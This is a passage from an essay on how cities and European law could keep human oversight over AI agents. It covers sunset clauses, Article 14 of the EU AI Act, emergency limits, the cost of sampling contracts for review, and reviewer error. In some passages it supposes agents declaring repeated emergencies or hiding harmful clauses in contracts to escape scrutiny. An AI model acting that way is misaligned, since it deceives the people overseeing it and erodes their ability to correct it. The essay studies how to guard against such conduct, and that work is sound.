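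For AI systems that governments introduce in emergencies, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date, and review boards that can revoke permission. A city could apply both to all its agents. The agents' authority would then lapse unless people renewed it, so people would not have to win a vote to take it back.

A sunset clause is credible only if someone else can do the work. In 2020, after cancelling school exams during the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount that the algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and that after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. It could do so because teachers still knew how to assess their students, whereas a council whose last accountants left ten years ago would have no one to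 take the work back.

### What European law requires

Human oversight is already part of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for problems
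- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results
- interpret the results correctly
- ignore, override or reverse a result
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

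These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 comes closest to power-sharing in requiring that people be able to override a result. But it sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Giving an official a stop button and one minute per case might satisfy a generous reading of the wording, but it would hardly meet the requirement that oversight be effective. The article also applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Agents that control the safety of an electricity grid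 or decide who receives benefits would probably qualify, but agents that divide a city's budget between roads and parks might not.

The article covers one system at a time, so it does not directly address agents that are each easy to oversee but act as a bloc, and it does not address agenda control at all. Because the organisation that uses the system appoints the overseers, a mayor could comply by appointing her allies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a related criticism by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that the Act borrows heavily from product safety law and pays too little attention to what happens after a system reaches the market.

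### Speed, cost and human error

All the institutional designs slow agents down. A power grid fault may need a response within seconds, which is too fast for a council to meet. But people can approve rules in advance and let agents act temporarily under them. AgentCity's software freezes suspicious work without waiting for the panel. A city could likewise let its grid agent cut off a district for up to an hour and require human approval for anything longer.

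Agents might then declare one emergency after another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that emergency powers often outlast the emergency even when people hold them. A monthly limit of, say, five hours would make repeated use visible and force people to decide whether to allow more, but someone would always have to be on call to extend the limit in a real crisis.

Review also costs money. Suppose agents sign 10,000 contracts a year and a person needs two hours, at $100 an hour, to check each one. Checking them all would cost $2 million, while checking only the 200 largest and a random 5% of the rest would cost $138,000. If the agents hide a harmful clause in 50 of the smaller contracts, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If they hide it in only one, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore catch repeated abuse but would probably miss a single small contract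 that hands over the payment system. People would need to review any contract that could do lasting damage, whatever its price.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, and reviewers catch half of these but also reject 5% of the good ones. They stop 10 bad proposals and lose 49 good ones. The review is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad proposal is at least 4.9 times the benefit of a good one. That is probably not true of proposals about park benches, but it easily could be for proposals to sell a reservoir or give up the power to replace the agents. This is a reason to keep human vetoes for decisions that are hard to undo.

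Replacing human judgement does not remove error. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a British system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to object because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque results.

Comparing error rates also makes sense only if everyone agrees on what a bad proposal is. An engineer can show that a council was wrong about the strength of a bridge. If the council prefers a park to a faster road, agents can tell it what the park will cost, but even a perfect record of accuracy would not entitle them to overrule the choice.
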